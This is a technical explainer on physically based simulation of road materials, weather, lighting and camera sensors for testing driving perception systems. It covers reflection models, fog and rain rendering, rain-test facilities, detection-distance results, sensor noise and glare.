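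The most common choice for D is GGX. Trowbridge and Reitz published it in 1975, and Walter, Marschner and colleagues (2007), in *Microfacet Models for Refraction through Rough Surfaces*, derived it again for rough glass. The name stands for "ground glass unknown", according to *Sampling the GGX Distribution of Visible Normals* (2018). In the notation of the University of Illinois' *Physically-based Rendering*, with θ as the tilt of a mirror from the surface's perpendicular, it becomes

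D = α² / (π × [cos²θ × (α² − 1) + 1]²)

The parameter α sets the roughness. At the centre of the highlight D equals 1/(πα²), so raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the peak nine times lower. The highlight also spreads, because D falls to half its peak at a tilt of about 4° for α = 0.1 and 12° for α = 0.3, and a reflected ray turns by twice the tilt. A polished bonnet reflects the sun as a small point that saturates a few pixels, while a worn one reflects it as a broad pale patch that can cover a number plate.

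Rendering programs define the roughness setting differently. In *9.6 Roughness Using Microfacet Theory*, pbrt takes α as the square root of the user's value, while many game engines square it. A setting of 0.3 therefore means α = 0.55 in pbrt and 0.09 in those engines, and the peak of D differs by a factor of 37. Copying a material between them without converting the roughness value changes how the surface reflects light.

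G, the fraction of the surface's microscopic mirrors that are both sunlit and visible to the camera, matters at shallow angles. With the sun and the camera both 10° above a surface of roughness α = 0.3, the formula in pbrt gives a G of about one half. The standard model also ignores light that bounces from one mirror to another, so it makes very rough materials too dark.

Together, these terms explain why a dry road shines when the camera faces a low sun. Real asphalt varies, but an illustrative example might have an albedo of 0.1, α = 0.5, and mirrors that reflect 4% of perpendicular light. When this road is lit and viewed from directly above, the shiny part of its BRDF is 0.013, less than half the matt part of 0.032. When the sun is 10° above the horizon and the camera faces it, looking down at the road at 10°, F rises to about 41% and the shiny part reaches 1.4, or 45 times the matt part.

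A vehicle model needs several materials. *The visual appearances of disordered optical metasurfaces* (2021) renders a car with Lambertian tyres, GGX wheel rims with the measured refractive index of chromium, and a glass windscreen with an index of 1.45.

### The wet road

The fraction F follows from Fresnel's equations, which give the reflection at the boundary between two materials. Most renderers use a shorter formula that Schlick published in 1994:

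F(θ) = F₀ + (1 − F₀) × (1 − cos θ)⁵

Here θ is the angle between the light and the perpendicular to the surface, and F₀ is the fraction of light reflected at θ = 0. Water has a refractive index of 1.33, which gives F₀ = (0.33/2.33)², or 2%. The table shows how much light a smooth film of water reflects into a camera 1.5 m above the road.

| Distance ahead | Angle θ | Schlick | Exact Fresnel |
|---|---|---|---|
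| 0 m | 0° | 2% | 2% |
| 2.6 m | 60° | 5% | 6% |
| 8.5 m | 80° | 40% | 35% |
| 29 m | 87° | 77% | 72% |

The exact values are averages over the two polarisations of light. At 80° the film reflects 46% of one and 24% of the other, so a polarising filter on the camera can remove more of the reflection than of the light from the road beneath. Schlick's formula does not include polarisation and overestimates the reflection at 80° by about a seventh, which is a small error compared with treating the road as matt.

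Suppose a car is driving towards a sun 10° high, with a white line 29 m ahead, on a road that receives 15,000 lux. When dry and matt, the asphalt has a luminance of about 480 candela per square metre and the paint about 2,400. A smooth film of water over both reflects the strip of sky just above the horizon. Perez's clear-sky formula, scaled to the 700 candela per square metre given earlier for the sky overhead, gives the part of this strip below the sun a luminance of about 18,000 candela per square metre.

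The film reflects 72% of that towards the camera, which adds roughly 13,000 to both the asphalt and the paint. It also lets through only about 28% of the light coming from beneath it, leaving 130 from the asphalt and 670 from the paint. As a result, the line is only 4% brighter than the road, instead of five times as bright. For a car going the other way, the film reflects a much dimmer part of the sky, and the line is about 22% brighter than the road.

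A good sensor can record a 4% difference, but ripples and half-dry wheel tracks change the reflection by far more. At 8.5 m, where the film reflects the sun, the pixels saturate and the line is no longer visible in the image.

Water also darkens the asphalt itself. Light that enters a dry surface reflects wherever stone meets air. Water in the gaps has a refractive index closer to the stone's, which cuts the reflection at each boundary from 4% to about 0.4% for stone with an index of 1.5. Light therefore travels deeper, and the material absorbs more of it. A simulated wet road needs a lower albedo as well as a smoother surface. If a tester changes only the roughness, the road looks too pale wherever the camera doesn't see a mirror-like reflection, such as close to the car when the sun is behind it.

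### Signs and markings under headlamps

At night, the brightest surfaces are often retroreflective, meaning they return light towards its source. Road markings contain glass beads that bend incoming light to a focus near the back of each bead. The paint there reflects the light, and the bead bends it again on the way out. Many signs use tiny prisms instead.

For each lux of headlamp light, a matt white sign has a luminance of at most 1/π, or 0.32 candela per square metre. Even basic white retroreflective sheeting typically has to reach about 70 when the lamp and the viewer are almost in line. A microfacet model reflects most strongly in the mirror direction, so it can't reproduce this strong reflection back towards the lamp. Without a separate retroreflective term, a simulated sign under headlamps is roughly 200 times too dim, and a detector may miss it even though the real sign would be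 conspicuous.

The returned light forms a narrow cone, so a marking's brightness depends on the camera's position. Lundkvist, Øbro and Sørensen (1982), in *Reflection properties of road markings in headlight illumination*, examined how the reflection depends on the observer's eye height, distance and sideways position. For a marking 30 m ahead, the angle between the headlamp and a camera 1.5 m high is about 1.6°. For a lorry with slightly higher lamps and a camera 2.5 m high, the angle is 3.2°. The same marking can look dimmer from the lorry, so a material tuned for one vehicle may be wrong for the other.

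Rain makes road markings look dimmer because water covers the glass beads and changes how they bend light. It also makes the road look black, because a smooth film of water reflects most of the headlamp light away from the car. Light from a headlamp 0.65 m high hits the road 30 m ahead at almost 89° from vertical, and the film reflects about 87% of it onwards. Light from an oncoming car's headlamps reflects into the camera and appears as long bright streaks. *Performance of road markings and road surfaces* (2012) therefore treats a driver's own headlamps and opposing headlamps as separate cases.

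The lamps need accurate models too. *ISETHDR* (2024), a set of simulated high-dynamic-range driving scenes, uses calibrated spectra for common headlamps and street lights. It also extends the pbrt renderer so that a lamp can have a limited beam angle, because pbrt's ordinary area lights shine too widely for a headlamp.

### Measured roads and materials

Road-lighting engineers have measured asphalt and concrete for decades. Their r-tables describe how bright a road looks to a driver looking down at 1°, for many positions of a street lamp. Two numbers summarise each table. Q0 is the average luminance per lux, and S1 measures shine by comparing the reflection of slanting light with that of light from overhead. *Pavement surfaces*, a page from the lighting-design program AGi32, lists a Q0 of 0.10 for a standard concrete, 0.07 for a standard asphalt and 0.08 for a glossy asphalt. Because they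 differ in shine, two asphalts with nearly the same average brightness can look quite different when viewed towards a low sun.

Q0 is also easy to misuse as a measure of albedo. A matt surface with a Q0 of 0.07 would have an albedo of 0.07 × π, or 0.22, about twice the value used for asphalt above. But a road's Q0 is an average that includes shine at the driver's shallow viewing angle, so anyone who enters 0.22 as the albedo and then adds gloss counts that shine twice.

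The standard road-reflection tables are old. *Road surface and road marking reflection characteristics*, published by the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) in 2001, covers road lighting, daylight and headlamps. A CIE committee now warns that relying on this report can cause errors in average luminance, sometimes of more than 50%, because road surfaces have changed. The committee had data only from central Europe when it asked laboratories elsewhere for more.

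National practice simplifies further. *The effect of pavement material on road lighting performance* points out that British designers use one "representative" surface, modified for concrete, even though material, wetness and wear all affect reflection. Sweden has separate classes for dry and wet roads, but *Condition measurements of reflection properties of road surfaces in Sweden* (2020) notes that they are based on limited laboratory work. The Finnish Transport Infrastructure Agency's *Road Surface Reflection Properties* (2019) reports measurements on actual roads, including the effect of wheel tracks and regional differences.

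The viewing angle is a bigger problem for a driving simulator. A camera 1.5 m above the road looks down at 1° only at a point 86 m ahead, so the tables give no direct value for the road at 10 m. They also contain no colour data.

A goniometer can measure the full BRDF by moving a lamp and a camera around a sample. *How Dark is Dark?* (2026), a study of black materials, used one with an angular repeatability of 0.03° and averaged the measurements over a patch 4 mm square. A patch that size could fall on a single stone in coarse asphalt, so road samples need to be measured over a much larger area. A renderer can look up the measurements in a table and interpolate between them, or use a formula fitted to them, such as GGX, which takes less storage and is easier to edit.

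Laser scanners mounted on vehicles can cover whole streets. *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (2026) applies this approach to roads and their surroundings. However, the laser and its detector are in the same place, so the scanner measures only light that returns to its source, usually at a single wavelength. These data can help locate retroreflective signs, but they do not show how the road reflects sunlight when the sun is ahead of the car.

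### Materials set by eye

Artists create many simulated materials by adjusting colour and roughness until the surface looks right, but a material that matches from one viewpoint may be wrong from others. The asphalt in the dry-road example has a total BRDF of 0.045 when viewed from above, where a purely matt surface with an albedo of 0.14 looks the same. When the camera faces the low sun, the matt version is about 33 times too dark.

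Hoffman, Gotanda and colleagues argue in *Physically-Based Shading Models*, a course for film and game developers, that energy-conserving materials hold up under varied lighting. Older models needed laborious adjustment for each scene. The physics limits the artist to possible surfaces, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen surface matches the real road.

Some evidence suggests that more realistic rendering brings a perception model's results closer to those on photographs. For *Synscapes*, Wrenninge and Unger (2018) rendered 25,000 street scenes by tracing light paths, with physically based reflection and a simulated camera. They then tested DeepLab, a segmentation model trained on real street scenes from Cityscapes, without retraining it. Its mIoU was 78.8% on Cityscapes and 63.6% on Synscapes, but only 45.8% on images from the game Grand Theft Auto V and 23.9% on Synthia, an earlier synthetic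 dataset. A second model's scores followed the same order.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the materials, because the datasets also differ in geometry, layout and camera simulation, and Wrenninge and Unger designed Synscapes to resemble Cityscapes. They call the result suggestive rather than proof. The mixed scores for individual classes support that caution. DeepLab's IoU for road was 94.8% on Synscapes and 86.7% on the game images. For cars, whose paint and glass are the hardest surfaces to render, it was lower on Synscapes (72.7%) than on the game images (80.3%).

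### Albedo or illumination

Measuring materials from ordinary photographs is ambiguous because a pixel depends on the product of albedo and light, and many pairs of values give the same product. For example, dark asphalt with an albedo of 0.1 in full sun, at 100 units of light, reflects 10 units, as does pale concrete with an albedo of 0.5 in the shade, at 20 units. A program cannot tell the two surfaces apart from these pixels alone.

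*Scalable Scene Modeling from Perspective Imaging* (Song, 2024) recovers albedo from aerial photographs whose time and place are known. These give the sun's position, which is combined with the shape of the scene to work out where shadows fall. Song then compares points on either side of a shadow's edge, where the material is likely to be the same. If the sunlit point is five times as bright as the shaded one, the sun and sky together supply five times as much light as the sky alone. Dividing each pixel's brightness by the light reaching that point gives the albedo. Because the sun is a disk, part of it stays visible at a shadow's edge, so treating the edge as a hard boundary leaves artefacts in the result.

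Unless a material's albedo is separated from the lighting, a texture made from photographs includes the light and shadows present when they were taken. If a tree shaded part of the road, for example, a program that assumes full sun might give the shaded asphalt an albedo of 0.02 instead of 0.1. When a tester moves the sun, the renderer correctly adds a new shadow, but the old one remains as a dark patch. Where the two overlap, the asphalt is one-fifth as bright as it should be. If a detector mistakes the patch for an obstacle, it has failed on a scene that could not exist, even though the simulated sun and sky are accurate.

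Using correct albedo with the wrong lighting can cause the opposite error. Under the doubled skylight described earlier, a pedestrian in the shade is too easy to see, so the detector passes a test it might fail outdoors.

The two errors can also cancel. If a program models the shaded concrete as sunlit asphalt, its image still matches the original photograph exactly. The mistake appears only when the sun moves and lights the concrete, which should then reflect 50 units but reflects 10 in the simulation. A tester therefore can't validate the materials by comparing a rendered street with the recording it came from, and needs a second recording of the same street with the sun in a different place.

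## Fog, rain, snow and the camera itself

Light from a road or a sign passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens before it reaches the sensor. These change the image only slightly in clear weather, but in fog or heavy rain, or with the sun ahead, they can determine most of what the sensor records.

### The fog equation

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light out of the line of sight, which dims the object. They also scatter light from the sky into the line of sight, which adds a grey veil. Let β be the fraction of light lost per metre over a very short distance, and let A be the airlight, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. Over a short distance dx, the light I travelling towards the camera changes by

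dI = β × (A − I) × dx

The difference between I and A therefore shrinks by the same fraction in every metre. For an object with brightness J in clear air at a distance d, the camera records

I = J × exp(−βd) + A × (1 − exp(−βd))

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) bases this model on Koschmieder's law from meteorology. Visibility is the distance at which exp(−βd) falls to 5%, or 2.996/β. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, so β in fog is at least 0.003 per metre.

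A β of 0.02 per metre gives a visibility of about 150 m. At 100 m, exp(−2) is 0.135, so an object keeps 13.5% of its contrast with the fog behind it. The table shows the equation's results for the asphalt and white line from the first example, with an airlight of 80 units.

| Distance | Light that gets through | Asphalt | White line | Line brighter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 10 | 50 | 400% |
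| 30 m | 55% | 42 | 64 | 53% |
| 100 m | 13.5% | 71 | 76 | 8% |
| 150 m | 5% | 77 | 79 | 3% |

The equation needs only a clear image, a distance for every pixel, and values for A and β. The distances are the hardest to get right. If a depth map places a pedestrian at 80 m instead of 100 m, the pedestrian keeps 20% of the original contrast instead of 13.5%. The equation also assumes the fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog drifts in patches.

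### Fog lit by headlamps

Treating airlight as constant makes sense only if the whole line of sight receives the same light. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) notes that this assumption generally holds only for daytime images. At night, headlamps light the fog from one end of the line of sight, and each street lamp lights the fog around it.

With a β of 0.02, a metre of fog 5 m ahead of the car sends back about 600 times as much headlamp light as a metre of fog 50 m ahead. The nearer fog receives 100 times as much light because the beam has spread less, and the light crosses 90 m less fog on the round trip. This creates a bright veil just in front of the car, which the equation cannot produce with any single value of A.

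The equation also makes objects lit by the car's own headlamps too bright. Headlamp light crosses the fog twice, on the way to a pedestrian and on the way back. For a pedestrian 50 m away, about 13.5% of the light remains after both crossings, ignoring scattered light that still reaches the pedestrian. Applying the equation to a clear night photograph removes only the light lost on the return trip, leaving 37%.

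A more complete model adds up the light that the fog scatters towards the camera from every lamp. It needs a phase function, which gives the share of light scattered at each angle. The usual choice is the Henyey-Greenstein function, where θ is the angle by which the light turns:

p(θ) = (1 − g²) / (4π × (1 + g² − 2g × cos θ)^1.5)

The parameter g sets how strongly the droplets scatter light forwards. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), a method for changing the weather in driving videos, uses a g of 0.8. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a set of rendered foggy street scenes, uses 0.87. At 0.87, fog scatters about 3,000 times as much light straight ahead as straight back, so an oncoming headlamp has a strong halo. Both values are plausible for fog, but at 0.8 the veil of light scattered back from the car's own headlamps is about two-thirds brighter than at 0.87.

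SynFog traces light paths through the fog, so it includes light that scatters more than once. To check the method, Xie and colleagues built a glass chamber 1.5 m long with lamps at its front, filled it with mist and measured the density with a laser. They photographed a colour chart once a second as the mist cleared, then simulated the same chamber. Across the chart's 24 colours, the simulated values followed the real ones as the fog thickened, while those from the simple equation did not. The experiment reproduced night lighting, where the equation should be weakest. It also needed extremely thick fog, with visibility of just over 2 m, to dim the chart as much as the fog described above dims an object at 100 m.

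### Rendering rain and snow

A raindrop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 m/s. During a 10-millisecond exposure it moves 65 mm, so it appears in the image as a streak. The drop covers any one point of the streak for only 0.3 milliseconds, so it contributes about 3% of the light recorded there. With a 1-millisecond exposure, the streak is a tenth as long and the drop's share of the light is about ten times as large. A simulator therefore has to calculate streaks from both the camera's exposure time and the car's speed. Each drop also bends light from a wide area, usually including the sky, towards the camera, which makes streaks bright against a dark van and almost invisible against cloud.

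The Marshall-Palmer distribution, a standard formula for drop sizes in natural rain, gives the number of streaks. At 40 mm of rain per hour, it implies about 640 drops wider than 1 mm in each cubic metre of air. The camera can resolve only the nearby drops. The rest merge into a faint haze, which a simulator can model with the fog equation, using a β of about 0.004 (a visibility of 800 m).

That haze explains little of the damage that heavy rain does to images. At 30 m, the haze should remove about 10% of an object's contrast. *The Impact of Rain on Image Quality from Sensors* measured a contrast loss of up to 70% at that distance in artificial rain of 38 mm/h. The signal-to-noise ratio fell by 45% at 40 m, and colour errors grew by 42%. Wet targets, water on the optics and artificial rain denser than natural rain could all have contributed.

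Drops on the windscreen act as small lenses that show an upside-down, wide-angle view of the scene. The camera focuses far beyond them, so they appear as blurred patches. A 2 mm drop 5 cm in front of a lens with a 3 mm opening intercepts up to 44% of the light from a distant object and replaces it with light from elsewhere. The patch is almost 6° wide, enough to cover a 3 m width of road 30 m away. A realistic simulation traces light through each drop, blurs the result to match the lens opening, and changes the pattern of drops with every sweep of the wipers.

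Snowflakes fall at about 1 m/s, so the length of their streaks depends mostly on the car's speed. At 50 km/h and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, a flake leaves a streak about 14 cm long. Flakes are white and opaque, so they hide what is behind them instead of bending its light. To simulate snow on the ground, simulators usually cover surfaces according to how directly they face upwards, raise their albedo to about 0.8 or more, and add wheel tracks. A fair test also has to remove buried lane markings from the list of objects to detect.

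### Rain towers and fog chambers

Test facilities avoid much of this modelling by spraying real water in front of a real camera. Their rain still differs from natural rain, and it often doesn't match the setting on the control panel. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that the ROADVIEW project made at the CARISSMA outdoor rain field and at PAVIN, a fog and rain platform run by Cerema.

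| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

At a setting of 50 mm/h, a car at PAVIN gets a quarter more rain than a car at CARISSMA. Labels for rain intensity also vary. *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance* (Li, Bamminger and colleagues) used 25 mm/h as moderate rain, while researchers at the Virginia Smart Roads, Virginia Tech's test track, call 20 mm/h heavy.

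Rain also varies within a facility and is heaviest below the nozzles. Xia and colleagues measured 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m and compared the drops' sizes and speeds with those in about 10,000 samples of real rain. Two paths through this area received the equivalent of 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h. The researchers recommend describing a test by the rain along the sensor's path instead of by the facility's setting or a single gauge's reading.

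Drop speed matters because a rain gauge measures how much water lands, while a camera's image depends on how much is in the air. If drops fall 10% more slowly than natural ones, the air must contain 11% more of them to give the same reading. At the Smart Roads, drops fall from towers only 10 m high and land more slowly than natural rain, according to the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Weather Characterization* (2025). Their sizes are closer to those in steady rain than in a violent shower. Artificial snow is harder to describe because the instrument's readings depend on an assumed density.

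Rain test facilities are also limited by their length. A camera looking for a car 150 m away should look through 150 m of rain. The outdoor plant in *The Rain Test Domain* wets 600 square metres, which would be a strip 100 m long if it were 6 m wide. The rain area at the Smart Roads is about 200 m long.

### SensorRainFall

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) recorded SensorRainFall, a set of 1,231 labelled images, on the Smart Roads for *Perception Characteristics Distance*. A car with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser distance scanner) approached a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian, each one lane to the side of its path. The images show the targets from about 4 to 250 m away in four conditions: clear daylight, rain by day, rain at night, and rain at night under street lamps. The set has no images from a dry night, so the results do not show how much of the loss at night comes from darkness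 alone.

The rain rate is unclear. The paper gives 64 mm/h, but the supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives 20 and 40. The report the paper cites for its rate, *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024), gives averages of 21 and 40. The dummy wore a plastic poncho for protection, and because the poncho made it easier to see, the team kept it on in dry weather too.

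The study measures how far away a detector remains reliable. Each image receives a score equal to the predicted box's overlap with the true object (IoU) multiplied by the detector's confidence. A smooth curve is fitted to the average score as it falls with distance, and a statistical test identifies the distances at which the spread of scores changes. The perception characteristics distance is the farthest distance at which the score exceeds a chosen threshold with a chosen probability. For a threshold of 0.5 and a probability of 50%, this is where the average score drops to 0.5. If the probability must be 90% and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average must be at least 0.63, so the distance is shorter.

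The team averaged this distance over many thresholds and probabilities. The table shows the averages in metres for the saloon car.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
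| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

The detectors that ranked best and worst in clear daylight swapped places on a rainy night, so a clear-weather ranking would have been a poor guide to choosing a detector for rainy nights. Daytime rain reduced the distance by between 7% and 45%, depending on the detector.

The pedestrian was much harder to detect, with detection distances of 14 to 27 m in clear daylight and 5 to 24 m on a rainy night. Street lamps made all five detectors worse at finding the pedestrian, although they helped four of the five find the car. The paper does not explain this, but the poncho may have stood out more when headlamps were the only light on it. Five other models, which outline objects pixel by pixel, had a detection distance of zero for the pedestrian on a rainy night.

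Average precision sometimes ranked the detectors differently than distance did. On the rainy night, DyHead had the higher average precision (0.144, compared with 0.133 for GLIP), but GLIP had the longer distance (37 m, compared with 22 m) because its detection scores were higher and steadier. A distance-based measure is also less affected by uneven data. The median distance to the pedestrian was 156 m in the rainy daylight images and 106 m in the clear ones, which lowers average precision in rain for reasons unrelated to the weather.

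Jiang and colleagues used general-purpose detectors without further training and counted only each detector's most confident box, so their results are weak evidence about false alarms or the systems in production cars. In the 2024 report, ordinary cameras lost at least 60% of their detection range at 40 mm/h, while a camera with its own driver-assistance software lost only 20%, though it detected only the car.

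Driver-assistance systems in production cars can fail in rain. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four popular crossovers for *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). In simulated rain, the cars hit a stopped vehicle in 33% of emergency-braking runs at 35 mph and left their lane in 69% of lane-keeping runs, according to Automotive Fleet's *Lane Keeping Assistance Fails 69% of Time When Tested in Simulated Rainfall*.

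### Exposure and dynamic range

A camera's exposure control usually aims for a certain average brightness, so it sets a long exposure inside a tunnel lit to 100 lux. If the road outside receives 50,000 lux, the exit appears as a white patch that hides a car standing just beyond it. As the exit fills more of the image, the camera has to shorten its exposure by a factor of 500. If it can halve the exposure with each frame at 30 frames per second, this takes nine frames, or 0.3 seconds. A vehicle driving at 80 km/h travels almost 7 m in that time.

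A sensor with a wider dynamic range can record both areas at once. Manufacturers state dynamic range in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀ of the ratio between the brightest and darkest light the sensor can record. A range of 120 dB is a million to one, and each photographic stop adds 6 dB. A single 12-bit exposure covers about 72 dB. *ISETHDR* reports that lamps at night can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas beside them, so recording both requires 100 dB. The 22 stops that Maquignaz gives for an average outdoor scene equal 132 dB.

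*ISETHDR* simulates a car sensor that captures a wider range of brightness by using a large and a small light detector in every pixel. The small detector is 100 times less sensitive, so it still records the tunnel exit when the large one saturates, but at that brightness it collects few photons. If the large detector saturates at 10,000 electrons, the small one holds only 100, and its noise is about ten times as large relative to its signal. A sensor rated at 120 dB can therefore have a band of brightness within its range where noise hides faint differences.

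### Noise at night and in fog

Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N of them on average, its count varies by about √N between exposures. The electronics add read noise, r, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of N/√(N + r²). In bright daylight, a pixel might collect 10,000 electrons, for a ratio of about 100.

In dark parts of a night scene, a typical car camera collects a few dozen photons per pixel. If 28 arrive and the sensor detects half of them with a read noise of 3 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is 14/√23, or 2.9. A pedestrian 20% brighter than the background adds less than 3 electrons per pixel, while the noise is almost 5, so a single pixel cannot show the pedestrian reliably. Averaged over 100 pixels, the difference is about six times the noise, which is why a detector can still find a large, nearby person in a grainy image.

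Fog adds photons that carry no information about the object. Suppose each unit of light in the fog table produces 10 electrons. In clear air, the white line differs from the asphalt by 400 electrons, with noise of about 22. At 100 m in fog, the difference is 54 electrons and the noise is 28. Software that stretches the contrast amplifies the noise equally, so simulated fog images without sensor noise are too easy to restore.

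Xie and colleagues measured the effect of sensor noise by training a fog-removal network on SynFog with and without it, then running a detector on real foggy photographs the network had cleaned. Training with noise raised mean average precision from 69.5% to 71.5% on one real dataset and from 54.7% to 55.5% on another. A second network gained more from better modelling of the light, but only on the first dataset, where training on traced light paths gave 69.7%, compared with 59.7% for the simple fog equation applied to the same scenes. On the second dataset, both methods gave 55.3%.

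### Flare and veiling glare

Lens flare occurs when light leaves its intended path inside the camera. Dust, scratches and the edges of the lens opening scatter it into streaks and halos. Light can also reflect between glass surfaces and form ghost images. Coated surfaces reflect less than 1%, so less than one part in 10,000 of the light reaches the sensor after two reflections. But the sun is about 600,000 times as bright as the sky, so its ghost image would still be up to 60 times as bright as the sky if it stayed in focus. It usually spreads over a larger and dimmer patch.

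A simulator calculates scattering flare with a point spread function, which describes how the lens spreads light from a single point. *ISETHDR* derives this function from the shape of the lens opening and a pattern of dust and scratches, then applies it to every point in the scene. Pasting a flare picture onto a finished image is less accurate because an ordinary image does not record how bright the light source was. *ISETHDR* does not model reflections between lens surfaces.

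A dirty windscreen spreads light over a much larger area. Suppose a low sun delivers 50,000 lux to the glass and dirt scatters 1% of it evenly into the car. The scattered light forms a veil with a luminance of 50,000 × 0.01/π, or about 160 candela per square metre. On the dry road from the earlier example, where the asphalt has a luminance of 480 and the painted line 2,400, the veil reduces the line from five times as bright as the road to four times. Real dirt scatters light mostly forwards, so the veil is strongest near the sun. If it is ten times as strong there, the line appears only 1.9 times as bright as the road.

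Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, studied lasting damage and dirt on cameras, radar and lidar for the US road safety agency. Their samples included sandblasted and tinted panels, and they tested each kind of damage at three levels of severity. Road grime and poor repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range. A complete car either performed as before, performed worse or switched the driver assistance function off. Engineers should therefore record how clean the windscreen is during a test, as they do the weather.

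### How a low sun hides a traffic light

A car might be driving at 50 km/h towards a red light, with the sun 6° above the horizon and slightly to one side of the signal. The lamp is 5 m above the road and the camera is 1.5 m above it. The lamp appears 4° above the horizontal from 50 m away and 8° above it from 25 m. It therefore stays within 2° of the sun's elevation for 25 m of driving, or 1.8 seconds.

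A red traffic lamp that is 20 cm across and emits 200 candela towards the car has a luminance of about 6,400 candela per square metre. The unlit green lamp might have a luminance of 300, so the red one would be more than 20 times as bright in clear conditions.

The windscreen and lens scatter sunlight over the part of the image that shows the lamps. This glare adds 20,000 to the brightness of each lamp, raising the lit one from 6,400 to 26,400 and the unlit one from 300 to 20,300. The lit lamp is then only 30% brighter than the unlit one. About three-quarters of the light recorded at the lit lamp is white glare, so its red appears pale pink.

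The exposure then determines whether the image shows any difference between the lamps. If the camera exposes for the shaded road and saturates at 15,000, both lamps come out pure white. If it saturates at 40,000, the difference remains, but the road and pedestrians are darker and noisier. Doubling the dirt on the glass doubles the veil, leaving the red light only 15% brighter than the green.

Image processing can remove much of the remaining contrast. The processor sets the black level and white balance, fills in the colours that each pixel's filter blocked, and compresses the brightness range. If it uses a logarithmic curve to fit 120 dB into the 256 levels of an ordinary image, each level is about 5.6% brighter than the last. The red lamp is then five levels above the unlit one, but the wet lane marking in the earlier example, which was 4% brighter than the road, can disappear. Tesla has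 claimed that giving the network raw sensor data removes glare. Using raw data avoids the loss from processing, but it cannot restore saturated pixels.

Glare can make a red traffic light appear as a pale patch in a bright area, rather than the small red disc in a dark housing that the detector is meant to recognize. The detector may then miss the signal in every frame until the car has passed out of the glare. When a low sun is behind the car, sunlight reflecting inside an unlit lamp can instead make it look lit.

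### Simulating a camera from spectral radiance

To calculate noise, saturation and flare correctly, a simulator needs the amount of light reaching the camera in physical units, which an ordinary image doesn't preserve. The ISET tools, developed largely at Stanford University, therefore start from spectral radiance, the light at every wavelength arriving from each point. *ISETAuto* (2021) used them to generate random daytime street scenes for vehicle detection.

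The first step calculates the light that falls on the sensor. For a distant object with luminance L, seen through a lens with f-number N at an angle φ from the centre of the view, this is

E = π × L × cos⁴φ / (1 + 4N²)

At f/4, an object with a luminance of 1 candela per square metre produces 0.048 lux at the centre of the sensor. During a 16-millisecond exposure, about 28 photons of green light reach a pixel 3 micrometres wide, the number used in the noise example. At 30° from the centre, the sensor receives 44% less light. The simulator then spreads the light according to the point spread function, counts the photons that pass through each colour filter, adds noise, cuts off saturated values and applies the camera's image processing.

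*ISETHDR* renders each of its 2,000 scenes four times, once each for light from the sky, headlamps, street lamps and other sources. Because light adds up, a tester can turn day into night by weighting and summing the four images, without rendering again. But the shadows cannot move, because each scene has only one sky. As a check, the paper compares simulated night scenes with phone photographs at exposures between 5 and 40 milliseconds. The flare and saturated areas look very similar in size. As the exposure gets longer, a motorcyclist becomes easier to see, until the growing headlamp glare hides much of the rider.

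The choice of sensor had little effect on average detection scores. With the two-detector pixel, average precision stayed at 0.39 for cars and rose from 0.224 to 0.244 for people. Another sensor, which leaves some pixels unfiltered to collect more light, scored 0.35 for cars at night, against 0.32 for an ordinary colour sensor. *ISETHDR* argues that averages hide the benefit in rare scenes such as the tunnel exit, where the two-detector pixel preserves detail that an ordinary capture loses. It shows this with example images but gives no separate detection scores for such scenes.

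Newer tools make it easier to simulate a particular camera. The simulator in *A physics-based sensor simulation environment for lunar ground operations* (2024) lets users set the aperture, exposure time, sensitivity and focus, and adjust each stage to fit a real camera. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) compares simulated and real photographs of colour charts at several apertures and exposure times, and compares motion blur at exposures from 30 to 130 milliseconds.

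*VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) renders a clean sequence once, then replays it through models of ordinary cameras, lidar, thermal cameras and other sensors, so a tester can change the exposure or read noise without rendering the scene again. Fitting the lidar model to a real device reduced its average depth error, but the dataset is indoors and none of the case studies involves steering a vehicle. Before using the camera model to test low sun, a tester would have to compare it with a real camera pointed at the sun through the windscreen of the car that will carry the camera.

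## Tests on recorded images: added corruptions and real bad weather

Simulating camera images from the physics of light requires a detailed model of the whole scene. Corrupting photographs that are already labelled takes only a few lines of code, and many researchers assume that the results carry over to real weather. They can check that assumption with recordings made in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

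### The corruption recipe

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for such tests with ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of a standard test set for image classifiers. They designed it to measure the effect of common faults rather than worst-case attacks meant to fool a model. They found that relative robustness had hardly changed from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to the much more accurate ResNets that followed.

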